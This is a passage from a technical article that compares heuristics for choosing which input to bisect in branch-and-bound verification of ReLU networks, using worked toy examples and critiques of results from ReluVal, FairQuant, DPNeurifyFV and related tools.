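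If the property holds with a margin, a verifier that always bisects the coordinate with the largest smear score will eventually stop, provided the slope bounds are valid on the whole box and never grow when a box shrinks. Suppose some path of bisections went on forever. At least one coordinate would be cut infinitely often, so its width and score would go to 0. Since no other score was larger when that coordinate was chosen, all the other scores would go to 0 too. The mean value form would then give a lower bound close to f(c), which is positive because of the margin, so the verifier would have proved the property on the box and stopped. This argument requires the verifier to compute the mean value bound alongside its usual one and keep the better of the two, which takes little extra computation once it has the slopes.

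### Seven nodes on the example network

In the example network, x1 has slope 0.1 and x2 has slope 6. The slope in x3 is −1 from h3 plus 2·[0, 1] from the undecided neuron h4, so it lies in [−1, 1] and its absolute value is at most 1. With widths 6, 1 and 2, the scores are 0.6, 6 and 2, so the longest edge, x1, has the lowest score and the shortest, x2, has the highest.

| Box to cut | Scores of x1, x2, x3 | Next cut | Lower bounds of the halves |
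|---|---|---|---|
| whole box | 0.6, 6, 2 | x2 | −0.6 and 2.4 |
| x2 in [−0.5, 0] | 0.6, 3, 2 | x2 | −0.6 and 0.9 |
| x2 in [−0.5, −0.25] | 0.6, 1.5, 2 | x3 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

The tree has 7 nodes, compared with 15 for splitting the longest edge. Both trees are three cuts deep, but here each cut of x2 proves one half immediately, so only one box remains open at a time.

This tree still has four more nodes than the tree that starts with x3, because the two cuts of x2 didn't improve the bound for the hardest box to prove, which stayed at −0.6 until the verifier cut x3.

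### Variation is not looseness

The smear score measures how much the output can vary, but the useful quantity for a verifier is the error in its lower bound. In the example, the two are almost unrelated. The output varies most with x2, but it is linear in x2, so the linear bound captures that part exactly and all the error comes from x3.

When a coordinate reaches the output only through decided neurons, cutting it doesn't change the bound on the half that contains the end of the interval where f is lowest. The bound on the other half rises by half the smear score. At the root, the bound has to rise by more than 0.6. Cutting x2 raises it by 3 on the better half, enough to prove that half, while cutting x1 would raise it by only 0.3 and leave both halves unproved.

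This is why mistakenly bisecting a linear coordinate with a high score often adds fairly few nodes to the tree. Suppose the slope in x2 were 60 instead of 6, with the constant adjusted to keep the minimum at 0.4. The rule would cut x2 five times before x3, but each cut would prove one half, and the tree would have only 13 nodes. The mistake adds many more nodes when the bound is far below zero, as it may be with hundreds of undecided neurons. If the root bound had been −4, a rise of 3 would not have proved the better half, and the verifier would have had two open boxes instead of one.

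The mismatch was less serious for the bounds that Csendes and Ratz used, which came from plain interval arithmetic, where even a linear coordinate can cause error through the dependency problem. In the distance-and-angle example, halving the angle improved the upper limit from interval arithmetic on both halves. A linear bound is already exact in that example, so the same cut leaves it unchanged on the worse half. As bounding methods handle the linear part of a network better, the smear score predicts the remaining error less well.

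Several papers on later verifiers make the same criticism. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) argues that the relaxed neurons cause the over-approximation, so a splitting rule should use information about those neurons instead of slopes between inputs and outputs. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) rejects both the gradient and the interval width as estimates of the error an input causes. *Out of the Shadows* points out that a split chosen by local gradient need not tighten the computed output set. A score based on the size of that set did better on ACAS Xu and on a language benchmark.

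Csendes and Ratz also tested an old variant, due to Eldon Hansen, that partly measures error. It multiplies the width of the coordinate by the *width* of its slope interval instead of by the largest slope, so a coordinate with a constant slope scores 0, however steep it is. In the example network, the scores become 0, 0 and 4, so the rule cuts x3 first and finishes with 3 nodes. On the 39 minimisation problems, it did about as well as the smear rule, with 72% fewer function evaluations than the longest-edge rule. But it depends even more on the bounding method. With interval arithmetic on the distance-and-angle example, both inputs score 0, so the rule doesn't distinguish the cut that proves the property from the one that doesn't.

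## How ReluVal estimates each input's influence

ReluVal uses a smear score to choose which input dimension to bisect, and it computes the score in two passes through the network. The forward pass bounds the output and records an interval for each neuron's derivative. The backward pass uses these intervals to bound the output's derivative with respect to each input.

The score adds little computation. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, and the forward pass computes two linear functions of them for each neuron, or twelve numbers including the constants. The backward pass for a single output computes only the two ends of an interval for each neuron, so it takes roughly a sixth as much work.

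### The forward pass

For every input in the box, the neuron's value lies between the two linear functions, a lower one and an upper one. In the first layer, both equal the neuron's weighted sum. In later layers, the lower function combines the previous layer's lower functions where the weight is positive and its upper functions where the weight is negative. The upper function does the reverse.

At each ReLU there are three cases:

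- If the upper function is never positive in the box, the neuron always outputs 0. ReluVal sets both functions to 0 and marks the derivative as [0, 0].
- If the lower function is never negative, the neuron passes its input through. ReluVal keeps both functions and marks the derivative as [1, 1].
- Otherwise ReluVal treats the neuron as undecided and marks the derivative as [0, 1]. The lower function becomes 0. The upper function survives if it is never negative in the box, and otherwise its largest value replaces it.

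Replacing a function with a constant discards all information about how the neuron depends on the inputs. In the example network, ReluVal does this only to h4, which it encloses between 0 and 1. Replacing ReLU(x3) with 0 gives f ≥ 0.1x1 + 6x2 − x3 + 3.7, with a minimum of −0.6. The root bound is the same as before, as are the trees for the longest-edge and smear rules.

### The backward pass

The backward pass starts with the weights of the output layer. At each hidden layer, ReluVal multiplies the current interval for each neuron by that neuron's mark. It then multiplies by the weights leading into the layer and adds up the contributions to each neuron of the layer before. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps an interval's ends. Once it has processed the first hidden layer, ReluVal has one interval per input.

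*FairQuant* has a small network that is convenient for following the arithmetic. It makes hiring decisions from an interview score x1 (1 to 5), the applicant's gender x2 (0 or 1) and years of experience x3 (0 to 5):

h1 = ReLU(2x1 + 0.5x2 + 1.2x3)

h2 = ReLU(−0.2x1 + 0.7x2 + 0.4x3)

output = 0.2h1 − h2.

A positive output is a positive decision. For x2 = 0, the input of h1 lies in [2, 16] and that of h2 in [−1, 1.8], so h1 has the mark [1, 1] and h2 has [0, 1]. Multiplying by the output weights gives 0.2 at h1 and [−1, 0] at h2. The last step goes back to the inputs:

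| Input | Through h1 | Through h2 | Gradient interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, interview score | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | −0.2 × [−1, 0] = [0, 0.2] | [0.4, 0.6] |
| x2, gender | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.7 × [−1, 0] = [−0.7, 0] | [−0.6, 0.1] |
| x3, experience | 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 | 0.4 × [−1, 0] = [−0.4, 0] | [−0.16, 0.24] |

The interview score has width 4 and experience has width 5, so their smear scores are 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2. Gender is fixed here, so it cannot be bisected. The rule therefore bisects the interview score, although experience has the wider range.

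### How undecided neurons widen the intervals

With one hidden layer, these intervals are exact as long as the undecided neurons can switch on and off in any combination. With more layers they are usually too wide. Multiplying by [0, 1] stretches an interval until it includes 0, and multiplying by the weights adds up the widths. If the interval at neuron j has width δ_j, and w_ji is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, then the interval at i has width

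|w_1i|·δ_1 + |w_2i|·δ_2 + …

before ReluVal applies the mark for i. The true slopes can cancel between neurons, but these widths never do.

An extreme case is a network with six hidden layers of two neurons each. The neurons in each layer compute ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), and the next layer receives their difference, which equals z. The network outputs its input x unchanged, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But if x ranges over [−1, 1], all twelve neurons are undecided. In the backward pass, each layer turns an interval [0, g] into [0, g] + [0, g] = [0, 2g], so after six layers the gradient interval is [0, 64]. The smear score is 128, although the output varies by only 2. Bisecting at x = 0 decides all twelve neurons, and the gradient interval shrinks to [1, 1] on both halves.

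The scores are least reliable near the root of the search tree, where the boxes are large and most of the undecided neurons occur. A useless cut there doubles the whole tree rather than one branch. However, a score that greatly overestimates the slope may still lead to a useful cut, because an input gets a very wide interval when many undecided neurons lie between it and the output, and the lower bound loses precision in those same neurons.

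The score doesn't measure whether a cut will make any neurons linear, though. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine (2026) cut along arbitrary hyperplanes chosen to make more neurons linear, instead of bisecting one coordinate.

### Absolute value or upper limit

Wang and colleagues define the score in two different ways. Their text uses the largest absolute value of the gradient, as in the usual smear score, while their pseudocode for choosing a cut multiplies the width by the *upper limit* of the gradient interval. The two versions agree when the upper limit has the larger absolute value, as it does for both inputs in the hiring example, but can otherwise differ greatly.

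Suppose

f = 1.2 − 2x + ReLU(x) + 0.1t, with x and t in [−1, 1].

The minimum is 0.1, at x = 1 and t = −1, so the property holds. ReluVal replaces the undecided ReLU(x) with 0 and gets a lower bound of 1.2 − 2 − 0.1 = −0.9. The slope in x lies in [−2, −1] and the slope in t is 0.1. Using the absolute values of the slopes, x scores 4 and t scores 0.2, so the verifier bisects x. This decides the neuron on each half, and the lower bounds become 1.1 and 0.1. Both are positive, which completes the proof with 3 nodes.

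With upper limits, x scores −1 × 2 = −2, and t still scores 0.2. However narrow t becomes, its score stays positive, so the verifier never cuts x. Because x keeps its full range, the bound can't rise above −0.7 on any box, and the verifier keeps cutting t forever.

The upper-limit version also depends on the arbitrary choice of which direction of an input counts as positive. Reversing the sign of x2 in the example network, in both the input and the weights, leaves the problem unchanged, but the slope becomes −6 and the score drops from 6 to −6. The rule then happens to cut x3 first and finishes with 3 nodes instead of 7.

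The paper doesn't make clear which version produced its results. The mistake may have mattered less than these examples suggest, because ReluVal has a second test that detects inputs with purely negative slopes.

### Inputs that need no cutting

ReluVal's monotonicity test checks whether an input's gradient interval is entirely positive or entirely negative. If it is entirely positive, the output always rises with that input, so the output is lowest at the lower end of the input's range, whatever the other inputs are. A verifier can fix the input there, and if the output's lower bound over the remaining inputs is positive, the property holds on the whole box. If the interval is entirely negative, the verifier can fix the input at the upper end instead.

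Wang and colleagues require the derivative to be always positive or always negative, but an interval with 0 as an endpoint is also enough. If the slope is in [0, 64], the output can't fall as the input increases. An input that reaches the output only through undecided neurons always has 0 in its gradient interval, so it can never meet the stricter requirement.

In the example network, the slopes in x1 and x2 are always positive, so the test fixes x1 at −3 and x2 at −0.5. This leaves

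f = |x3| + 0.4, with x3 in [−1, 1].

The lower bound is still −0.6, because fixing the two linear inputs doesn't help with h4. But now x3 is the only input left to cut. Cutting it raises the bound to 0.4 on both halves, so the smear tree shrinks from 7 nodes to 3.

Fixing an input can also improve the bound immediately if that input feeds an undecided neuron. In the function with x and t, the slope in x is always negative, so the test fixes x at 1. That decides the neuron, and the bound becomes 1.2 − 2 + 1 − 0.1 = 0.1. This proves the property without a cut, so the upper-limit score can't lead to a bad choice of input.

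The test doesn't help an input whose gradient interval is mostly negative. Suppose one input has the gradient interval [−10, 0.1] and another has [−3.2, 3.2], their input ranges are equally wide, and the gradient intervals don't tighten. The first input would score about three times as high as the second if the scores used the largest absolute values. With upper limits, the second scores 32 times as high as the first, so the verifier bisects the second input five times on every path before the scores tie.

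ReluVal's published version of the test keeps both ends of each monotonic input instead of just one. Both are needed if the property limits the output from above and below, but one is enough if the property only requires a single f to be positive. In the example network, two monotonic inputs give four combinations of ends, two of which would still need a cut of x3. Counting the root, the verifier would compute bounds for nine boxes, compared with seven without the test.

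Wang and colleagues argue that an intermediate value can't cause a violation unless one of the ends does. This is true of a limit on a single output, such as property 1 for ACAS Xu, but a comparison between outputs can hold at both ends and fail in between, even if each output is monotonic. So even when it keeps both ends, the verifier has to compute the gradient of the difference between the outputs. It gets this automatically if it has added layers that turn the property into a single function f.

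### A small saving in depth, a large one in time

Wang and colleagues measured how much each part of ReluVal contributed to its performance. They report these reductions:

| Component | Deepest path | Average depth | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic bounds (linear functions instead of plain intervals) | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Cutting the input with the largest score | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
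| Monotonicity test | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

According to the text, the baseline for the selection rule was bisecting the inputs in sequence, but the table's caption gives plain interval analysis as the baseline for every result. The text also gives 96.04% as the largest saving in running time ("up to"), while the caption gives it as an average. Neither gives the depths in absolute numbers.

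The usual explanation for why a tree only 11% shallower takes 96% less time is that removing k levels from a balanced tree, where every path has the same length, divides the number of leaves by 2^k. A 96.04% reduction in time means the verifier finished about 25 times faster, which corresponds to 4.7 levels if time is proportional to the number of boxes.

But that explanation doesn't fit these numbers. If 4.7 levels are 10.85% of the average depth, the original tree was about 43 levels deep. A balanced tree of that depth has about eight trillion leaves, which would take three months to check at a million per second. The figures for the monotonicity test imply an even deeper tree, with about 54 levels.

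One possible explanation is that the trees were unbalanced, and Wang and colleagues report that they often were. They had to move work between processor threads during a run because a few branches went much deeper than the rest. Suppose that one half is proved after each of the first 23 cuts, and the one box still open then needs a full tree of 20 levels. Nearly all the leaves are at depth 43, but there are only about a million of them. If a better rule saves five of the last 20 levels, the average depth falls from 43 to 38, or 12%, while the number of leaves falls by 97%, which is close to the published pair of figures.

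The two percentages may instead come from different problems. If 96.04% was the best case and 10.85% was an average, they don't conflict, and the typical saving in time was smaller. The text's wording fits this reading better.

Depth is a poor measure of a selection rule, and the number of boxes would have been much more informative. In the example network, cutting x1, x2 and x3 in sequence takes 11 nodes, while the smear rule takes 7. The average leaf depth falls by 16%, from 2.67 to 2.25, and the deepest path stays the same length.

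The baseline is also weak, because cutting the inputs in sequence ignores both the network and the widths of the intervals. On a box with equal edges it makes the same cuts as the longest-edge rule, but the ACAS Xu boxes have very unequal edges, and the experiment doesn't include the longest-edge rule. ReluVal was also about 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but these are entirely different verifiers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of input. The ablation therefore supports using gradients over cutting in sequence, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the slopes and how much from the widths.

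The monotonicity test saved much less on the ACAS Xu networks than it does in the example network. One likely reason is that, with many of an ACAS Xu network's 300 hidden neurons undecided, few gradient intervals will have a single sign until the boxes are small, and by then most of the tree already exists.

### Fairness: scoring pairs of inputs

*FairQuant* adapts ReluVal's method to fairness, a property about pairs of people. A decision is fair to a person if changing only a protected attribute, such as gender or race, would not change the decision. For each box, the verifier bounds the output twice, once for each value of the protected attribute. If both outputs are certain to be positive or both negative, the network is fair to everyone in the box.

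Otherwise the verifier runs the backward pass for each value of the attribute and computes the influence scores from the averaged gradient intervals. In the hiring network, h1 is decided and h2 is undecided for both genders, so the two passes give identical intervals and averaging changes nothing. As before, the verifier splits the interview score, which is a whole number, into 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. Both outputs are positive throughout the second part, which proves fairness for 12 of the 30 pairs of applicants at once.

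Even when the outputs are monotonic in an input, checking this property only at the ends of that input's range can miss a violation. Here, both outputs rise with the interview score. For applicants with five years of experience, a score of 1 gets a negative decision for both genders, and a score of 5 gets a positive one for both. At a score of 2, however, the output is 0.4 for a woman and −0.2 for a man, so the decision is unfair.

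Averaging also has a weakness, because opposite slopes cancel. If an input has slope 5 for one group and −5 for the other, the average is 0, which gives no reason to bisect that input. But the gap between the two groups' outputs changes with slope 10 in that input, which could make the decisions differ. Taking the larger of the two absolute slopes would avoid the cancellation.

The pseudocode in *FairQuant* also has no absolute value, and its worked example uses the upper limits of the gradient intervals, 0.6 and 0.24. If the employer recorded interviews as ranks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the gradient interval for x1 would become [−0.6, −0.4] and its score would be −0.4 × 4 = −1.6. Experience would still score 1.2, so the verifier would cut experience first, even though the network and applicants were the same.

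A poor choice does more harm in *FairQuant* because it limits every path to 20 cuts. Its credit-risk data set has 20 inputs, so a path that cuts every input can cut each one only once. Boxes still undecided at the limit stay undecided, and on one credit network they contained 67% of all possible applicants.

Even so, the verifier found unfair decisions in all 32 test networks, compared with 20 for Fairify, an earlier tool that divides the inputs into equal chunks in advance and passes each to a logical solver. The verifier never took longer than about eight minutes, while Fairify often ran for half an hour. But the two tools differ in how they compute bounds as well as in how they divide the inputs, and the experiments don't compare the averaged score with any other selection rule.

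## Scores read from the linear bounds

ReluVal makes a separate pass through the network to bound the output's slopes. Verifiers that work with linear bounds can skip that pass. By the time alpha-beta-CROWN has to choose a cut, it has already computed the linear bound

f(x) ≥ a·x + b,

and the coefficient a_i is its slope in input i. With w_i again standing for the width of the input's interval, the coefficient score is

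C_i = |a_i| · w_i,

and the verifier cuts the input with the largest score. This takes one multiplication per input.

Li and colleagues call the coefficient score "smart branching", a name also used for BaBSB, Bunel and colleagues' form of lookahead. Unlike BaBSB, the coefficient score computes no bounds for the halves, so it is worth checking which method a paper means by "smart branching".

The formula also assumes a single linear bound. Property 3 for ACAS Xu holds if any one of four differences is positive, and alpha-beta-CROWN bounds such alternatives together, which gives four sets of coefficients. The verifier has to combine these sets or pick one, and the formula doesn't specify how. Properties that require several conditions at once are simpler, because the verifier proves each condition separately and can bisect different input dimensions for each.

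### What the score predicts

The score has an exact meaning if we pretend that a cut leaves a and b unchanged. With c the centre of the box, the minimum of the linear function is

a·c + b − ½(C_1 + … + C_d).

If the relaxation stays the same, halving input i leaves this minimum unchanged on one half and raises it by C_i/2 on the other. The rule therefore picks the input that gives the largest increase.

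In the example network, the linear bound is 0.1x1 + 6x2 + x3 + 3.7 and the widths are 6, 1 and 2, so the scores are 0.6, 6 and 2. Here are the predictions next to the bounds that the verifier would actually get:

| Input cut | Predicted bounds of the halves | Actual bounds |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | −0.6 and −0.3 | −0.6 and −0.3 |
| x2 | −0.6 and 2.4 | −0.6 and 2.4 |
| x3 | −0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

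Five of the six predictions are right. The wrong one is for the half with x3 in [−1, 0], where the cut decides neuron h4 and removes the relaxation error. Only that improvement could have proved the property in one step, but the rule cuts x2 instead and builds the same 7-node tree as the smear rule.

The two rules agree here because only one neuron is undecided. In general, the coefficient score never exceeds the smear score, provided both use the same neuron intervals. Each relaxation line has a slope between 0 and 1, and ReluVal's backward pass covers every slope in that range, so |a_i| can't exceed the smear rule's slope bound.

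The difference can be large in deep networks. The six-layer network that outputs its input unchanged had a slope bound of 64 on [−1, 1]. In its linear lower bound, each layer multiplies the coefficient by α + ½, where α is the slope of the lower relaxation line. After six layers the coefficient is about 11.4 for α = 1, exactly 1 for α = ½, and 1/64 for α = 0. So the coefficient overestimates the true slope of 1 by much less than the slope bound does, if at all, but it depends on α, which the verifier can choose.

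### When tuning the slopes hides an input

The freedom to choose the slopes α can make these scores misleading. Akinwande and colleagues describe how a verifier can tune the slopes by gradient methods and get bounds competitive with those from linear programming. The tuning raises the minimum of the linear function over the box. Larger coefficients lower the function's value at its lowest corner, so tuning tends to shrink them. An input can end up with a coefficient of 0 even though it causes most of the error.

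This happens with the function that also defeated gradients taken at the centre of the box,

f = 0.3 − 2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.01t, with x and t in [−1, 1],

whose true minimum is 0.09. The first ReLU has a negative weight, so its upper line (x + 1)/2 applies. The second gets a lower line with slope α. Together they give

f ≥ (2α − 1)x − 0.7 − 0.2α + 0.01t.

The best slope is α = ½, which raises the bound to −0.81 but also makes the coefficient of x exactly 0. The score of t is 0.02, so the verifier cuts t. This changes neither the coefficient of x nor the error, so the verifier keeps cutting t forever, although a single cut of x would have proved the property.

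Treating every coefficient as at least 0.001 in absolute value prevents this. The score of x is then 0.002, and the score of t falls below that after four cuts. The proof finishes with 63 nodes, still far more than the 3 nodes of the best tree. Cutting the longest edge at every k-th level, as Boetius and colleagues do with BaBSB, would also guarantee progress.

The score has still performed well on benchmarks. *ReCIPH* (2022) introduced a heuristic that chooses the input using the linear relaxations and symbolic relations from the verifier's own analysis, so it needs no extra computation. *Out of the Shadows* lists it as a rule based on the size of the relaxation's coefficients. On a set of benchmarks that included ACAS Xu and an industrial network, it clearly outperformed naive and gradient-based rules. It reduced the number of subproblems by one to two orders of magnitude in the best cases,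 and by less in typical ones. These counts are more direct evidence than the depths reported for ReluVal.

### Scoring the neurons instead of the output

The coefficients of the output's bound may not reflect the source of the error, but a verifier also has coefficients from bounding the hidden neurons. To find a hidden neuron's interval, it bounds the neuron's input above and below by linear functions of the network's inputs. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* builds a splitting score from these functions and uses it in the verifier DPNeurifyFV. The score adapts an idea of Henriksen and Lomuscio, whose 2021 rule used the relaxation errors directly but only worked with parallel relaxation lines.

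Let l_ji and u_ji be the coefficients of input i in the lower and upper functions of neuron j. If the functions stay the same, halving input i raises the neuron's lower limit by |l_ji|·w_i/2 on one half, and lowers its upper limit by |u_ji|·w_i/2 on one half. When the two coefficients have the same sign, each half gets one of the improvements. When the signs differ, one half gets both. Adding up the improvements over the undecided neurons gives the score

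D_i = ½ · w_i · (sum over undecided neurons j of |l_ji| + |u_ji|).

For an ACAS Xu network, which has 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons, computing the scores means adding up at most 3,000 numbers per box. This is less work than evaluating the network once.

The restriction to undecided neurons is essential. In the example network, every neuron is in the first layer, so its lower and upper functions are both equal to its weighted sum. The score for each neuron is then the width of the input times the size of its weight:

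| Neurons in the sum | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Score of x3 | First cut | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only h4, which is undecided | 0 | 0 | 2 | x3 | 3 |
| all four | 6 | 1 | 4 | x1 | 7 |

When the sum includes all four neurons, x1 scores highest because cutting it narrows the interval of h1 more than any other cut narrows any neuron's interval. But h1 is decided, so the verifier already treats it exactly, and narrowing its interval doesn't help. With only h4 in the sum, the rule produces the best tree.

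The score also works for the function with x and t. Both undecided neurons depend on x and neither depends on t, so x scores 4 and t scores 0, whatever slopes the verifier chose. More generally, an input that feeds no undecided neuron scores 0. The verifier never needs to cut such an input, because the linear bound is already exact in it.

The weakness is that every undecided neuron counts equally, even if it barely affects the output. Suppose the example network has a fifth neuron, ReLU(x1), with an output weight of 0.001. This neuron is undecided, and its relaxation lowers the bound by only 0.003. But it gives x1 a score of 6, compared with 2 for x3, so the verifier cuts x1 first and needs 7 nodes again.

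The score also depends on how the network's weights are divided between layers. Since ReLU(10z) = 10·ReLU(z), multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's output, but it makes that neuron count ten times as much in the score. The longest-edge rule has a similar problem with the units of the inputs, but neurons inside the network have no natural normalisation that would fix it.

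On ACAS Xu, DPNeurifyFV did much better with the score than without it. The experiment ran properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, with a limit of 60 seconds for each of the 180 instances, and removed one component at a time:

| Version | Properties proved | Total time | Counterexamples found | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 133 | 39.9 s | 45 | 12.8 s |
| without the splitting score | 132 | 245.6 s | 45 | 100.2 s |
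| tests box centres as counterexamples | 133 | 40.5 s | 45 | 25.8 s |
| without fresh variables | 124 | 1,253.5 s | 45 | 137.3 s |

By default, the verifier looks for a counterexample at the corner of the box where the linear bound is most pessimistic, instead of at the centre. It can tighten the bounds with fresh variables, which represent the outputs of some hidden neurons as extra inputs to the later layers, so that opposite contributions from the same neuron can cancel.

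Without the score, proofs took about six times as long in total. The paper doesn't name the rule that replaced the score, so this result doesn't show how much time the score saves over the longest-edge rule. ZoPE, which cuts the longest edge, proved 132 properties in 124.4 seconds, half the time DPNeurifyFV took without its score. But ZoPE also computes its bounds differently, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule either. Total times are also sensitive to a few hard cases, and four instances that ran close to the 60-second limit could account for all of the extra 206 seconds.

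### Direct and indirect influence in zonotopes

Some verifiers enclose the network's values in a zonotope instead of between two separate linear functions. A zonotope writes each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. There is one variable for each input, and every undecided neuron adds another to represent its relaxation error. In the example network, x1 = 3e1, x2 = 0.5e2 and x3 = e3. The usual zonotope relaxation encloses the undecided neuron as

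ReLU(x3) = 0.5e3 + 0.25 + 0.25e4,

where e4 is the new error variable. Substituting this into the output gives

f = 4.2 + 0.3e1 + 3e2 + 0·e3 + 0.5e4.

The lowest value is 4.2 − 0.3 − 3 − 0.5 = 0.4, so a zonotope verifier would prove this property without a cut. The formula still shows how an input influences the output. The coefficient of e3 is 0, so x3 influences the output's range entirely through the error variable e4, which exists only because the interval of x3 includes both positive and negative values.

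*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two effects of a split. A narrower input range can tighten the output bounds directly, or it can leave fewer neurons undecided and so reduce the relaxation error. The paper's tool, VeryDiff, proves that two networks behave alike, for example before and after some weights are removed. It estimates each input's influence on the output bounds with a calculation similar to forward-mode differentiation, which carries sensitivities from the inputs towards the outputs. This requires two extra matrices and two extra matrix multiplications per layer, so it takes more computation than reading off coefficients.

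Counting indirect influence doesn't guarantee a better choice. If a rule adds direct and indirect influence, x2 gets 3 in the example and x3 gets 0.5, so x2, the linear input, still scores higher. Teuber and colleagues leave a detailed analysis of splitting strategies to future work. VeryDiff was often many times faster than other tools, but its speed isn't evidence for the splitting rule because the tool also introduced a zonotope version of differential verification, an existing method that bounds the difference between two networks at every layer.

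*Out of the Shadows* does test its rule separately. It measures the size of the output zonotope by the square root of the sum of the squares of all its coefficients, written ‖Y‖, and asks how quickly that size changes with each input's range. With r_i for half the width of input i, the enclosure-gradient score is

E_i = r_i · ∂‖Y‖/∂r_i.

Undecided neurons get a similar score, with half the height of the relaxation error in place of r_i. The verifier then splits the input or neuron with the highest score.

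In the example, ‖Y‖ is the square root of 0.09 + 9 + 0.25, or about 3.06. The scores are 0.03 for x1 and 2.94 for x2. The relaxation error scores 0.08, whether it is assigned to x3 or to neuron h4. The rule would choose x2 because it measures the size of the whole output set, and most of that size is real variation rather than relaxation error. It also counts any outputs that don't matter for the property.

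Even so, it did far better than the local-gradient rule, which multiplies r_i by the length of the output's gradient at the centre of the box:

| Benchmark and measure | Local gradient | Enclosure gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: instances solved, of 186 | 183 | 185 |
| ACAS Xu: average subproblems | 8,580.5 | 620.3 |
| ACAS Xu: most subproblems | 430,403 | 36,134 |
| ACAS Xu: average time | 1.8 s | 0.8 s |
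| ACAS Xu: longest time | 85.2 s | 15.1 s |
| Sentence classifiers: instances solved | 87.4% | 89.2% |
| Sentence classifiers: average subproblems | 6,334.1 | 1,478.1 |
| Sentence classifiers: average time | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |

The averages cover only instances that both versions solved, so the comparison is fair. On ACAS Xu, the enclosure gradient needed about a fourteenth as many subproblems as the other version. The ratio is still about 15 without each version's largest tree, so a single extreme instance doesn't explain the difference. Time fell by only a little over half, probably because a graphics processor handles many subproblems at once and so gains less from a smaller tree.

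The result is harder to apply to input selection alone. Both versions could split neurons as well as inputs, so part of the saving may come from better choices of neuron or a better balance between the two kinds of split. Both also trimmed each box by discarding inputs that the current bounds already proved safe. The local gradient is the weaker form of the smear rule, because it doesn't give a valid bound on the slope over the whole box. The experiment shows that the gradient at one point is a poor guide, but it doesn't compare the enclosure gradient with coefficient scores or the longest edge.

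### Estimating how far each relaxation will shrink

DPNeurifyFV's score would be more reliable if it weighted each neuron by its effect on the output. The weights could come from the dual solution of a linear program, which is the basis of shadow prices, or from the backward pass that produces the linear bound. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) uses the backward pass for a related problem, finding all the inputs in a box that lead to a given set of outputs. Its networks use smooth Bernstein polynomials in place of ReLUs.

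The method encloses each neuron's curve between two parallel lines. Let β_j be the vertical distance between the lines for neuron j, and let Λ_j be the coefficient of that neuron's output in the backward pass. Because the lines are parallel, the gap between the upper and lower linear bounds on the network's output is exactly the sum of

θ_j = |Λ_j| · β_j

over all the neurons. So θ_j is the part of the gap that neuron j causes. If the target involves several conditions, the method works with an undecided one that has a large gap.

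Next comes an estimate of how much a cut would reduce each part. Let S_ji be the share of neuron j's input interval that comes from input i. In the first layer, this is the size of the weight times the input's width, divided by the sum of the same products over all inputs. For later layers, the method multiplies the shares from layer to layer. Halving input i shrinks the neuron's interval by a factor of about 1 − S_ji/2. For a smooth curve, the distance between the lines shrinks with the square of the interval, so the input score is

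B_i = sum over neurons j of θ_j · (1 − (1 − S_ji/2)²).

The same idea works on the example network, with parallel lines around the ReLU. Neuron h4 has an output weight of 2 and a distance of 0.5 between its lines, so θ is 1. The other neurons are decided and contribute nothing. All of h4's interval comes from x3, so x3 scores 0.75, x1 and x2 score 0, and the rule cuts x3. Adding the fifth neuron with weight 0.001 gives x1 a score of 0.001, so that neuron no longer changes which input the verifier cuts. Moving a factor of 10 between a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights has no effect either, because Λ_j and β_j change in opposite directions.

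The score can also be used to compare halving an input with splitting a neuron. Splitting a neuron halves its own interval, which removes about three quarters of θ_j. Halving an input affects every neuron, but by less. If five inputs contribute equally to every neuron, halving one removes about 19% of the total gap, so splitting a neuron is better only if that neuron causes more than a quarter of the gap. With 3,072 equally contributing inputs, as many as in a small colour image, halving one removes about 0.03%, so splitting almost any neuron that contributes to the gap is better. Albool and Shoukry found that input cuts made up 99.6% of the splits on a simulated running robot with 17 inputs.

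For ReLUs the estimate is rougher, because the relaxation error doesn't shrink with the square of the interval's width. A neuron with input in [−1, 9] has a distance of 0.9 between its bounding lines. Halving that interval gives a distance of 0.8 on [−1, 4] and 0 on [4, 9], while the formula predicts about 0.23 on both halves.

The shares can also be wrong in deeper layers because they ignore cancellation. Suppose a second-layer neuron receives h_a − h_b + h_c − 0.5, where h_a and h_b both equal x1 + 3 and h_c equals x2 + 0.5. This sum simplifies to x2, but the formula attributes 12/13 of its interval to x1. Taking the shares from the neuron's linear bounds, as DPNeurifyFV does with its coefficients, would avoid this mistake.

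Albool and Shoukry compared their complete method, BernBRS, with a baseline that splits inputs and uses CROWN-style bounds. On image classifiers, the baseline certified no part of the desired input set in any of the 108 runs, despite making about ten times as many splits. But BernBRS also splits neurons, several at a time, and shrinks boxes between splits, so the result can't be credited to the input score. It remains untested on ReLU networks such as ACAS Xu.

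## Shadow prices: estimating how neuron bounds will move

Coefficient scores treat the relaxation as fixed, but a cut often helps mainly by tightening it. Rubies-Royo and colleagues attributed loose bounds to relaxed neurons, so they designed a rule that estimates how each candidate cut would change the limits of every hidden neuron's input, then measures how much relaxation would remain.

Their verifier finds these limits with linear programs, which minimise or maximise a linear function under linear constraints. For a given neuron, the constraints are the limits of the input box and the triangle relaxation of every undecided neuron in earlier layers. Minimising the neuron's input gives its lower limit l, and maximising it gives its upper limit u. The verifier has to go through the layers in order, because each layer's triangles depend on the limits already found for the neurons in that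 layer.

### What a shadow price is

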